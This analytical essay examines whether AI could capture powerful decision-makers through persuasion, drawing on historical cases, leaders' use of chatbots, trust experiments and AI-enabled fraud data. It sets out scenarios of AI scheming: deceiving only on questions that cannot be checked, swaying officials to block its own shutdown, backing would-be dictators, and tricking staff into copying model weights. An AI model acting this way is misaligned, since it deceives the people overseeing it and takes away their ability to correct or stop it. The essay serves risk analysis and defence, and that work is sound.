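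Park Geun-hye, president of South Korea from 2013, had known Choi Soon-sil for about forty years. Choi's father, a religious leader, had befriended Park after an assassin killed her mother in 1974. Choi held no office but received confidential documents and edited the president's speeches. Companies gave about 77 billion won, then roughly $65 million, to two foundations she controlled. In October 2016 a television channel reported finding drafts of Park's speeches on a tablet linked to Choi. Parliament impeached Park that December, and the Constitutional Court removed her in March 2017. Courts convicted both women, so the judges evidently didn't see Park as merely a victim.

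### What capture took

| Persuader | Time from first contact to greatest influence | What the target wanted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasputin | About 10 years | A healthy heir, reassurance | Murder |
| Lysenko | About 20 years | Quick harvests, someone to blame | Khrushchev's fall |
| Lindemann | 19 years | Science made clear | Churchill's election defeat in 1945 |
| Reis | A few months | A large printing order | Journalists and bank inspectors |
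| Curveball | About 3 years | Evidence of Iraqi weapons | Searches in Iraq |
| Choi | About 40 years | A loyal confidante | Files on a tablet |

Lysenko's time runs from his first claims about vernalization to the 1948 conference, because the Soviet state knew of him long before Stalin personally supported him.

Most of these people built up trust over years, and none won control through one brilliant argument. Reis was much faster because he falsely claimed the authority of the Bank of Portugal, which Waterlow trusted, so he didn't have to earn its trust personally. Modern fraudsters do the same when they use deepfakes to impersonate a company's boss.

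Exclusive access mattered, but it took different forms. Waterlow heard nothing from the real bank because the fraudsters carried the letters, and American analysts could not easily question Curveball. Nicholas received plenty of warnings but disregarded them, and Stalin treated critics as saboteurs. A minister's staff would therefore have to do more than make sure he hears other opinions. If an AI adviser had already convinced him that his generals were hiding something, he would take their denials as confirmation.

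The persuaders also told their targets what they wanted to hear. Lysenko promised harvests sooner than honest geneticists could, and Rasputin told a beleaguered Tsar that God wanted him to keep his power. Rasputin also opposed the war Nicholas had decided to fight, but failed to dissuade him. This pattern is worrying because chatbots tend to agree with their users, although an adviser that only agrees can't easily change a ruler's mind.

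It also makes blame hard to assign. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler has a 70% chance of ordering something disastrous without an adviser and a 90% chance with him. If the ruler has the adviser and gives the order, there is only about a 2 in 9 chance that the adviser made the difference (20 ÷ 90). Stalin, Churchill and the Bush administration all seem to have leaned towards their decisions already, so their cases look more like this example than like control by an adviser. Waterlow is the clearest exception, since it would never have printed the notes without the forged contract. But it thought it was serving its client, so Reis only had to deceive it about the facts.

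These cases therefore offer little support for superhuman persuasion in the strong sense, the ability to get any chosen person to do any chosen act. But they suggest that a much less skilled persuader could do great harm by finding a powerful person already close to a terrible decision.

### Why the cases cannot give a success rate

Ten famous captures could have come from 100 attempts or 100,000, which would make the success rate 10% or 0.01%. Historians can't tell which is closer, because a flatterer whom a king dismissed after a week seldom appears in the archives. Some successes must be missing too. If Reis had taken over the Bank of Portugal, he might have stopped any investigation into his banknotes.

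Cases also become famous because they are dramatic. Nicholas and Alexandra favoured another holy man besides Rasputin, Mitya Kozelsky, whom few people outside Russia remember. The most quoted account of Rasputin's murder comes from Prince Yusupov, one of the killers, who had lost his fortune in the revolution and needed his memoirs to sell.

Selection bias also weakens the lessons about trust and flattery. Most rulers have an old friend who tells them what they want to hear, and most of those friends never cause a catastrophe. To know whether long friendship makes capture more likely, we would need to compare captured rulers with similar rulers who weren't, and nobody seems to have done this systematically.

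Comparing the same persuader at different points in a career is more informative. Lindemann lost the argument about radar in the 1930s but defeated Tizard in 1940. He probably hadn't become a far better debater in between, but his friend Churchill had become prime minister. Lysenko's fortunes likewise depended on who ruled and what that ruler needed. Access to the right person at the right time seems to have mattered more than changes in the persuader's skill.

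### Which human limits an AI would escape

The court advisers each served one ruler at a time, but a single AI model could advise ministers in twenty countries at once and look for the few already leaning towards a dangerous act. It wouldn't need an introduction from grand duchesses if the ministers' offices had already installed it. It also wouldn't need to attend a Kremlin meeting at ten at night, though human advisers didn't always have to be present either. Rasputin's advice reached Nicholas at the front in letters from the tsar's wife.

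A human persuader also risks prison or death, which must deter many people from trying. A model can't be imprisoned, but its operator might still fear punishment, and its developer can withdraw it from every office on the same day. A model working in many places is also more likely to be discovered. If each of twenty governments independently had a 10% chance of exposing it in a given year, it would have only a 12% chance of getting through the year unexposed. Conversations with an AI often leave a written record too, and a few files on a tablet were enough to ruin Choi.

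An AI would also lack some of these people's advantages. Rasputin and Lysenko benefited from being peasants, because the Tsar and the Soviet leadership each had political reasons to admire peasants. Choi had known Park for decades and been with her through her bereavement. People can prove their loyalty through sacrifice, as a friend does by standing by a disgraced politician, but an AI has no career or reputation to lose. But a minister might trust an AI because it has no career to advance, and forget that its owner has one.

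Lindemann is the closest human parallel to an AI adviser. He explained technical subjects clearly and drafted the letters that put his advice into effect, and AI assistants already do both. Before 1940, a committee of other experts was enough to stop him. A minister could get the same protection by putting an AI's advice to independent experts, as long as they didn't all consult the same AI.

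## Judge whether swaying a few people would be enough

Winning a powerful person's trust doesn't mean controlling what he does. Rasputin had known the Tsar for nine years when Nicholas went to war against his advice. To cause harm by swaying a key person, an AI would have to reach them and persuade them to do a particular thing. That act would then have to be enough to cause the harm, without anyone undoing it in time.

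The first step depends mostly on the habits of people in office, and the second on how persuasive the AI is. The last two depend on laws and procedures, most of which predate AI.

### Leaders who already ask chatbots

Campaigns managed a long conversation with perhaps 1% of the voters they texted. Reaching a leader can be much easier, because some leaders now consult chatbots on their own. Before he became president of South Korea, Lee Jae Myung said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. In 2026 he published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his view that the heads of investigative agencies could attend Cabinet meetings. According to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026), his office said he had used it to check legal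 facts, not to make decisions.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, uses chatbots. His press secretary told a newspaper that no security-sensitive information went into them and that they served as "a sounding board", according to Euronews (2025). That addresses concerns about leaks, but a chatbot can still give a slanted reply to a question that contains no secrets.

*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) describes how little outsiders can learn about officials' use of chatbots. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Anthropic's Claude. He gives it loose thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, and usually repeats this four or five times. When Marsh's organisation, AlgorithmWatch, asked for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not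 used chatbots in his role as minister. Marsh finds it hard to see how such thinking could fall outside the job.

The highest-stakes report concerns Donald Trump. InternetUA's *Трамп може радитись з ШІ щодо важливих політичних рішень* (2026), a Ukrainian article that relays reporting by Politico and Time, describes a White House meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025. Trump reportedly spent several hours questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, and asked how Venezuelans would react if the US captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was an unpopular dictator and that Venezuelans might welcome his capture. A few weeks later, Trump ordered the military to attack Venezuela and seize Maduro.

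This order of events doesn't show that Grok influenced the decision, since someone who asks how a country will react to an operation is probably already considering it. But if the report is accurate, a chatbot advised a president about an act of war while its owner was in the room. Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, demanded that the White House preserve all such exchanges. They warned that the answers could be inaccurate or manipulated, according to Digital Journal's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

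This kind of access requires almost no adoption across society. Suppose that 200 people (ministers, their closest aides, senior generals and the central bank's board) make or closely shape the most important decisions in a country of 50 million. If all 200 used an AI assistant at work and nobody else did, 0.0004% of the population would be users, and no national survey would detect them. For a real example, the British government built an assistant called Redbox for its officials. Marsh reports that it had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, about one in 10,000 people in the country. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot for free. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that technology spreads slowly is about millions of people and firms changing how they work, whereas a government can change which AI assistant its officials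 use in a few months.

### Trust in an adviser that is wrong

Most persuasion experiments involve one conversation, but a minister would consult the same assistant repeatedly and might learn whether to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether people learn this.

In the third, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then received advice on five of the questions, one at a time, and could change their answers. Some got a one-line hint, and the rest had a short conversation with GPT-4.5. On the first four, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question. On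 the fifth, the assistant argued against a correct answer that the student had been about 95% sure of.

The table gives the share of students who gave up their correct answer after a conversation.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who never learned the correct answers followed an assistant that had been wrong four times at least as readily as one that had been right four times (48% versus 38%). That gap could easily be chance, since each group had only about 50 people. These students did resist some bad arguments. When the assistant disagreed with them on the first four questions, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But this didn't make them warier of it on the fifth question.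 In the second experiment, where students were unsure of their answers to the final question, about 90% accepted the assistant's answer whatever its record.

Feedback helped students recognise a bad adviser. But it also made them trust a good one, and two thirds followed that adviser when it misled them on the fifth question. A minister can check an assistant's dates and its summaries of reports. If it passes those checks for a year, he will have good reason to believe it on the one question he can't check. Testing an AI's record is therefore poor protection against one that deceives only on important questions.

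A good record helped human advisers less than it helped AI. In the fourth experiment, which used paid volunteers and a newer model, GPT-5, 90% of people accepted the final answer of an AI that had been right every time before, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. But these advisers were other participants, who often knew no more than the person they were advising.

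The students were also bad at judging why an adviser was wrong. Those who knew they had received only wrong answers rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. A minister who catches a false claim might therefore assume it was an honest error.

These were puzzles with little at stake, and most conversations ended within minutes. A minister deciding on war has more reason to be careful and a staff to check facts, but he may get worse feedback than the students did. If an assistant tells him that a neighbouring state will attack within a month and he strikes first, the neighbour will probably fight back, and he may never find out that the prediction was false.

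An AI with no aim of its own could also mislead a leader. Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". Marsh's team found some support for this in small tests of the kinds of prompts officials might write. Telling a model which politician an answer was for could reverse its assessment of the evidence, even when the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. The effect would be greatest on leaders who were already close to a terrible decision, as several of the captured rulers were.

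### Decisions one person can make alone

Even a completely persuaded person can do little harm if their office gives them little power to act alone. At the other extreme, nobody in the United States except the president can order a nuclear strike. The National Security Council first put this rule in writing in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*.

According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, the president can ask military leaders for advice before ordering the use of nuclear weapons but doesn't need their agreement or that of Congress, and neither can overrule the order. Officers have to follow only legal orders, but if they doubted that an order was legal, they would be more likely to consult the president and try to change it than to refuse. The law doesn't forbid the president to use nuclear weapons first.

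Existing safeguards such as codes and locks would not stop a president whom someone had talked into a nuclear launch, because his order would be authorised. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains that past reforms aimed to stop rogue commanders and accidental launches, while today's reformers want to prevent an unwise first strike.

For this one decision, the third step is nearly certain and the fourth offers almost no protection, since nobody can call back a missile. The risk therefore depends almost entirely on the first two steps. Presidents have overwhelming reasons not to start a nuclear war, and persuading one to do so is surely much harder than persuading one to support a tariff. But even the 7 in 10,000 chance that the minister in the earlier example would give in would be an intolerable risk for a president deciding on a nuclear strike.

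An attack warning would leave little time for persuasion by argument. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that a president might have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. An AI that summarised the warning data could sway that decision without superhuman persuasion if the president believed a mistaken summary.

Some members of Congress think the president could consult them before a nuclear launch when no attack is under way. Defenders of the present system reply that the president can already choose to wait, and that being able to launch promptly helps deter enemies. This reply is reasonable for accidents but weaker for a president who has been misled, because he may not see any reason to wait.

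### Decisions that need several people

Most important decisions need more than one person. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He argues that change becomes harder when there are more veto players and when they disagree more.

Suppose three people must all agree to an act, and an AI has an independent 10% chance of swaying each of them. The chance of swaying all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the AI tries this on a hundred separate groups of three, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. The table shows what happens when the chance per person doubles, with a million voters for comparison.

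| | 10% chance per person | 20% chance per person |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt on three people | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts | 10% | 55% |
| Voters swayed out of a million | 100,000 | 200,000 |

If the AI becomes twice as persuasive, it sways twice as many voters, but one attempt to sway all three key people becomes eight times as likely to succeed. A modest improvement could therefore matter much more on the key-person route than on the mass-exposure route, but only where several people must agree. If one president can act alone, the chance of swaying that president only doubles.

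These percentages are illustrative, and 10% is a very high chance of getting someone to act against their duty. At 7 in 10,000 per person, the chance of swaying three independent people would be about 1 in 3 billion, so requiring three signatures would give almost perfect protection.

The calculation for a hundred attempts also assumes that nobody reports them. Suppose each person who isn't swayed has a 5% chance of reporting the attempt, and one report ends the whole campaign. If the AI had a 10% chance of swaying each person, it would succeed before anyone reported it only about 0.8% of the time, no matter how many groups it planned to approach. With a 20% chance, it would succeed about 6.5% of the time. The risk still rises about eightfold, but both figures are far smaller than in the table.

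A board or legislature usually needs a majority, so an AI's chance of swaying the outcome depends heavily on how the members already lean. Imagine a nine-member central-bank board on which nobody supports a reckless cut in interest rates. An AI with a 10% chance of swaying each member has about a 0.09% chance of winning the five votes it needs. If four members already support the cut, it needs only one of the other five, and its chance rises to 41%. Committees therefore protect well against proposals that nobody likes but much less well when the vote is close, and a persuader could wait for a close vote.

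Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) that every leader, even a dictator, depends on a winning coalition, the supporters without whom he would lose power. In a democracy these may be millions of voters, while in a dictatorship they may be a few generals, police chiefs and party officials. An AI adviser to a dictator might therefore have few people to persuade, but those people can remove the dictator if the AI leads him to threaten their interests. The theory doesn't imply that they reliably would, because a leader who could easily replace his supporters can expect them to stay loyal through a lot of bad policy.

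### When everyone consults the same model

Multiplying the three chances makes sense only if the three people's responses are independent. If all three use the same AI, their responses probably aren't. The model may give each of them the same false claim, and when they meet, each will seem to confirm what the others have heard.

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of swaying each person on one occasion in ten, when it makes a strong case, and about a 3% chance on the other nine. Each person's overall chance of being swayed is still 10%, so testing people one at a time would not reveal the difference. But the chance that all three give in rises from 0.1% to 3.4%, because they now tend to be wrong on the same occasions. Over a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 97% if strong cases turned up independently in each. If one of the three took independent advice, the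 chance of success in a single attempt would fall from 3.4% to 0.5%.

Marsh describes how this could happen in a government without anyone plotting it. Officials who prompt chatbots in similar ways get similar answers, so an apparent consensus may only reflect that similarity. By the time the answers reach ministers, perhaps nobody will have weighed the alternatives.

Using different chatbots may help less than hoped. After the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that would produce many of the odd figures. Several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, although they warned that it was simplistic. Marsh admits that nobody can prove the administration got it from a chatbot. The example still shows that rival products can give the same poor advice, presumably because companies train them on much the same text.

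A shared model has one disadvantage for a persuader. If it gave each of the three a different story, tailored to what would move them, they could find out by comparing what it told them. Telling them all the same thing would be safer, but it would limit how far the persuader could tailor its arguments.

### Undoing the act, and blocking it

The most important protection at the fourth step is time for people who weren't involved to object. They have weeks or months when a central bank makes a bad interest-rate decision, which it can reverse at its next meeting, or when a legislature passes a law, which it can repeal. By contrast, the capture of Maduro was over before Congress could have voted on it.

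Veto players can make it harder both to act and to reverse an act. If a president changes something by order, his opponents usually need a new law to reverse it, and if he vetoes that law, they need two thirds of both houses of Congress to override him. An office is a particularly attractive target for a persuader if one person can use it to act but reversing him takes hundreds of people.

Requiring several people to agree also helps anyone who wants to prevent an act. Suppose three officials must all consent before a company has to switch off a faulty AI system, and the system has an independent 10% chance of persuading each of them to refuse. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, compared with 10% if only one official had to consent. Since a rule that makes it harder to persuade people to approve a launch also makes it easier to block a shutdown, institutions have to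 decide which mistake would be worse.

### The dispute over whether a few people are enough

*slightly super persuasion will do* grew out of an argument between its author and a friend. The friend thought there was something like an efficient market for power, because people adapt to new tricks and society pushes back when strange things happen. Nobody could therefore take over society as suddenly as a hacker takes over a computer. The author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each took over a country, and that an AI could do the same by backing several ambitious people and dropping those who made no progress.

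Many political adventurers fail, as the post concedes, so the famous successes are weak evidence that backing such people would work. Suppose that 100,000 people in a century seriously plan to seize a state and ten succeed. All ten dictators had a plan, but only one plan in 10,000 worked. The portfolio argument is better because it doesn't require any one person to succeed, but it has the same problem as the hundred attempts. Each proxy is another person who might talk, and an AI that backed thousands of would-be dictators would be hard to hide.

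The post also proposes a much shorter route, in which an AI persuades the heads of AI companies. Its author thinks they are unusually easy to win over because they already expect AI to turn out well and are biased towards what they helped to build. Their companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere, so the author argues that a company head under an AI's influence could use that code to spread spyware. Company heads are certainly easy for their own models to reach, but an executive who wanted to do this would still need engineers to build the spyware and colleagues to overlook it, and any of them could refuse or go to the police.

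That protection would weaken if AI did the colleagues' work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, that anyone seizing a state has so far needed many people's cooperation, and that AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials would remove that need. Persuasion is only one of the abilities that concern them, and the leader in their scenarios is generally using the AI, not being persuaded by it. Still, their argument applies to the third step for a persuaded leader, because the fewer people it takes to carry out an order, the more harm one person can do by giving it.

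A reader of the LessWrong post asked what an AI would do with such influence if it couldn't yet run a civilisation without humans. Another answered that it would convince everyone that AI was now safe and speed up the building of robots. But "everyone" includes rival companies, regulators and sceptical engineers, so this plan would require mass persuasion, not just swaying a few people. The AI would have to win attention and overcome opposition, as in any other campaign.

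Sceptics about capture rely mostly on rival advisers and the kind of institutional limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, argues that the more powerful a person is, the more they need a network around them that holds their power to account. President Lee's dispute shows such a network at work. Because he published Gemini's answer, an opposition lawmaker, Na Kyung-won, could reply that Gemini had also warned that his argument might threaten the agencies' neutrality. She accused him of framing his question to get the answer he wanted. Nobody could challenge Trump's use of AI in the same way, because he told reporters that he used it but didn't want to say how.

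Publishing a chatbot's answers is an easy safeguard, but it works better for a constitutional argument than for a secret attack, because officials can't publish advice about the attack. In secret matters, the check has to come from people inside the government who have their own sources of information. The sceptics' case is strong when an act requires many people, many weeks or a public vote, which covers most of what governments do. Their case is much weaker for a strike that one leader can order in secret within the hour. There, requiring a second person's consent would add more protection than another adviser, provided the second person had not asked the same chatbot.

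## Count the harm from targeted phishing and impersonation

Criminals already use AI to persuade people they have chosen in advance, even if those people have never used a chatbot. These frauds are small-scale versions of the key-person route, usually for money. They leave police reports and bank records, so we can count some of the harm.

Spear phishing means sending one chosen person a deceptive message to obtain money, access or information. Deepfake impersonation means using AI-generated voice, video or text to pass as a real person the target trusts. Fraudsters often combine the two.

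In both targeted phishing and impersonation, the attacker mainly deceives the target about who is speaking. A finance manager who gets an email from her chief executive asking her to pay a supplier by noon needs little persuading, because paying suppliers is her job. A criminal who forges that email only has to make her believe that an ordinary instruction came from the right person, much as Reis did when he ordered banknotes in the Bank of Portugal's name. An AI trying to argue a minister into a strike would have a much harder task, since it would have to change his mind about what to do.

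### What AI changes

To write a convincing message to a particular person, a fraudster first has to research them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) did the research and writing by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes each, mostly spent collecting public information. Their AI tool did both for about four cents per email, and its research was accurate and useful 88% of the time. Models also write fluently in many languages, so people can no longer rely much on bad grammar to spot a scam.

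AI can copy voices and faces too. Security specialists quoted in ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here's what to do* say that voices are cheaper and quicker to fake than convincing video, and that criminals can now clone a voice live and answer the target's questions. Senior executives are easy to imitate because recordings of their talks and interviews are public.

The lower cost of researching targets matters most in attacks on ordinary people. A gang hoping to steal tens of millions from a bank could always justify spending half an hour, or even several weeks, on research. AI probably helps that gang most by copying a voice or face.

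### What the phishing experiments found

Heiding and colleagues also tested their tool on 101 people, recruited mostly through universities. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but didn't know that the emails would be deceptive or that the researchers would record their clicks. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups.

| Email | Share who clicked the link |
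|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited to get past filters | 12% |
| One email by human experts, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI for each person | 54% |
| The same, with a human checking and editing | 56% |

The tie between the AI and the experts is approximate. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the AI's emails could be 27 points above or below the rate for the experts' email. The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show how much the personal research helped. The experts sent everyone the same email, which offered students and researchers a chance to collaborate on a project, and it worked about as well as messages written for each person. A suitable offer may have been enough. The researchers expect individual research to matter more with a larger and more varied audience, where no single offer suits everyone.

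Clicking a link also does not always mean losing money. Heiding and colleagues had no data on how many clicks lead to a payment, so they used a typical online marketing rate, 2.35%, and an industry estimate of $136 per successful fraud. On those assumptions, 1,000 AI emails would bring 540 clicks, about 13 payments and roughly $1,700, and would cost about $50 to write and send. Human experts who spent half an hour on each email would need 500 hours, which would cost about $17,000 at the average American wage and $2,700 at the average Russian one, so they would lose money either way. AI therefore makes it profitable to target people who were previously not worth the effort.

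A later trial had a less striking result. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked a link. The trial had no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI deceives older people better than an ordinary fraudster does. The volunteers may also have been more careful because they knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days.

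### False bosses and false ministers

Real frauds show what happens when the target has something to lose. In 2024, fraudsters used deepfakes of senior colleagues on a video call to trick a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup into making 15 transfers worth £20 million, or about $25 million.

Impostors also pose as government officials. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists a 2025 warning about messages from people pretending to be senior US officials. In summer 2025, someone used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable that The Washington Post obtained. US officials told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

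In 2025, fraudsters cloned the voice of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, and phoned wealthy business people to ask for money, supposedly to free kidnapped journalists. One target, Massimo Moratti, sent almost €1 million to a foreign account. He later got the money back, according to Playtech.ro's *Fraudă de 95 de milioane de euro la o bancă din Italia*.

That article is mainly about a much larger fraud at Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, and relays what two unnamed sources told Reuters. In February 2026 Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the group's chief executive, Carlo Messina. It asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. Then a caller using an AI copy of the voice of a senior partner at a leading law firm confirmed the instruction. Molesini told the finance department to make the transfers,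 and the bank sent €95 million (about $108 million), mostly to China and Hong Kong.

The authorities recovered about €53 million. About €36 million is still missing, and the published figures don't account for the remaining €6 million. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and the sources say he is not under investigation. The bank declined to comment, so some details here could be wrong. The Italian press reported the fraud only in September, seven months after it happened, which suggests that other banks may have lost money without the public hearing about it.

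Fraudsters in Singapore staged a fake government meeting and took at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million) from a businessman. According to The Independent Singapore's *SPF*, they first wrote to him posing as the country's cabinet secretary and asked for urgent funds because of tensions around the Strait of Hormuz. They sent a guarantee with the prime minister's signature and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. He then joined a Zoom call that seemed to include the prime minister, the president, foreign officials and financial firms. The fake prime minister thanked him for attending, according to CNA's *Police obtain footage of fake Zoom meeting in scam impersonating PM Wong*. The businessman discovered the fraud in May 2026, when he contacted the real cabinet secretary.

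Fraudsters can steal just as much without faking a voice or face. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) reports that a chief executive transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition, more than Arup lost to deepfakes, after fraudsters posed as the firm's chairman on WhatsApp. It's therefore hard to know how much AI contributed at Arup or Fideuram, where the victims might have believed a text message alone.

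### How much of the loss involves AI

The FBI first counted complaints involving AI separately in its 2025 figures, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). In the table, business email compromise means fraud in which criminals pose as a company's boss or supplier, or take over a real account, to get a payment.

| Type of crime | Reported losses, 2025 | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
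|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and similar confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonation of government | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

The true share is probably higher than 4.3%, because victims usually can't tell whether a criminal used AI. The FBI says this about investment fraud. Even professional fact-checkers are often unsure. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 fact checks of content that might have involved AI, and the fact-checkers were certain that it did in only 33. An employee who has read one fluent email from someone posing as the chief executive has much less evidence. Singapore's police don't count AI frauds separately,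 according to *The key to spotting a deepfake?* (Dhanaraj), a sponsored article that uses official figures.

On the other hand, AI may not have caused all the losses in which criminals used it. A gang that now drafts its emails with a chatbot might have stolen the same money with emails it wrote itself. The FBI's category also covers any complaint with "AI-related information", which could include a fake investment in an AI company even if the scammers used no AI.

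Total losses give another rough check. The FBI's annual counts of losses from business email compromise have stayed between about $2.7 billion and $3.1 billion since 2022, without the surge we should have seen if AI had made targeted fraud much more effective. Defences may have improved over the same period and hidden some of AI's effect.

Many victims never complain to the FBI, so the real losses are larger. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the Federation seems to have assumed that victims of AI fraud are as likely to complain as other victims, and its estimate adds no independent evidence about AI's share of the losses.

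About 71% of the losses in AI-related complaints came from investment fraud, in which criminals use false celebrity endorsements and thousands of simultaneous chats to find people willing to pay. This kind of fraud is much closer to mass exposure than to targeting key people. Business email compromise and government impersonation together made up only 4% of the losses.

A few large cases could change that picture. Fideuram's initial loss was more than three times the total American businesses reported losing to AI-related email compromise in 2025. That FBI total comes from only 135 complaints, and a single fraud of Fideuram's size in the United States would have more than quadrupled it.

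### Why some attempts fail

Attempts seem to be far more common than large losses. ITPro cites a Gartner survey in which 41% of corporate security chiefs reported an attempt to deceive an employee by phone in the past year, and 36% reported one by video call. Not all of these would have used AI, and companies may not disclose their losses. Even so, most attempts probably fail.

Some impersonation attempts fail because the target knows something the fraudster doesn't. In November 2026 a hospital worker in Nashik, India, received a video call from someone with her daughter's face and voice asking for tuition money. Her daughter was home for the holidays, so the woman questioned the caller, who hung up, according to ETV Bharat's *Nashik Woman Targeted In Deepfake Video Call Scam* (2026). In 2024 an employee of the password company LastPass received calls, texts and a voicemail from someone impersonating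 its chief executive and reported them instead of complying.

The usual advice for checking a suspicious call is to hang up and phone the person on a number you already have, as in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026). The Canadian Competition Bureau's *Watch out for AI-generated government impersonators* (2026) likewise recommends going through official channels. Calling back works even against a perfect copy of a voice, because the fraudster would also have to control the real person's phone.

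The Fideuram fraud shows how a check can fail. Molesini heard from a second person before he ordered the transfers, but the fraudsters had arranged that call too, so it gave him no independent confirmation. If he had called Messina's usual number, the fraud would probably have ended there.

Likewise, a second approval helps mainly because someone checks through a different channel. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fake video call from the boss convinces one employee in ten, and that a colleague must approve every large payment. If the colleague joins the same call and believes it seven times in ten, the fraud succeeds 7% of the time. If she is supposed to phone the boss separately, and fails to one time in twenty, it succeeds 0.5% of the time.

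The check also has to be compulsory, because people who are already convinced see no reason to make it. Fraudsters use urgency and secrecy to prevent it, as with the non-disclosure agreement in Singapore. An official from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, whom Dhanaraj interviewed, therefore advises people to look at what the caller wants and how hard he is pressing, and not to depend on flaws in the picture. Singapore's police did find flaws in the false Zoom call, including lips that didn't match the speech, but the businessman had sat through the meeting without acting on them.

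There is little systematic evidence on how much fraud these checks prevent, since frauds stopped by a phone call rarely make the news. But the reasoning is sound, and the checks take a few minutes per payment. Acting quickly after a mistake also helps. The Slovenian article *Spletni goljufi banki ukradli 95 milijonov evrov* reports that Fideuram quickly noticed something was wrong and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, and that more than half of the money was recovered.

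### What would turn such an attack into a catastrophe

Harm on this scale falls mostly on the victim and is limited by what the victim can pay. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to ask for something other than money, from someone who could grant it alone and could not undo it. Impersonation makes access and success easier, but the last two of the four steps depend on what the target controls.

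Suppose an engineer at an AI company gets a call from someone who sounds like her security chief and says that the servers are under attack and she must copy the model's weights to a backup site. Her loyalty to the company would not stop her from giving the weights away, because she would believe she was protecting them. A system with only ordinary skill at argument could deceive her this way if it had a convincing voice and the company did not require staff to verify such requests by calling back.

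Financial losses are also a poor measure of what attackers already obtain. The FBI describes job applicants who use false voices in online interviews, and it thinks they usually aim to get into private computer networks. Victims reported less than $13 million in losses from AI-related employment fraud in 2025, but that figure excludes most of the value of whatever the impostors accessed.

In 2016, before attackers had language models, a phishing email let Russian hackers into the account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. WikiLeaks published thousands of his emails in the last month before the election. Nobody can say whether this changed the result, but deceiving one person was enough to put the emails in front of millions of voters. An attack on a key person can therefore do its damage through mass exposure.

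Loss figures can't reveal a rare disaster before it happens. Suppose there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that impersonation caused $100 billion of damage. The expected loss would be $100 million a year, more than three times the FBI's figure for losses from AI-related email compromise, but in most years the statistics would show none of it. The probability is invented and could easily be ten times too high or too low. The frauds so far do little to narrow it down, because almost none of them aimed at anything so dangerous.

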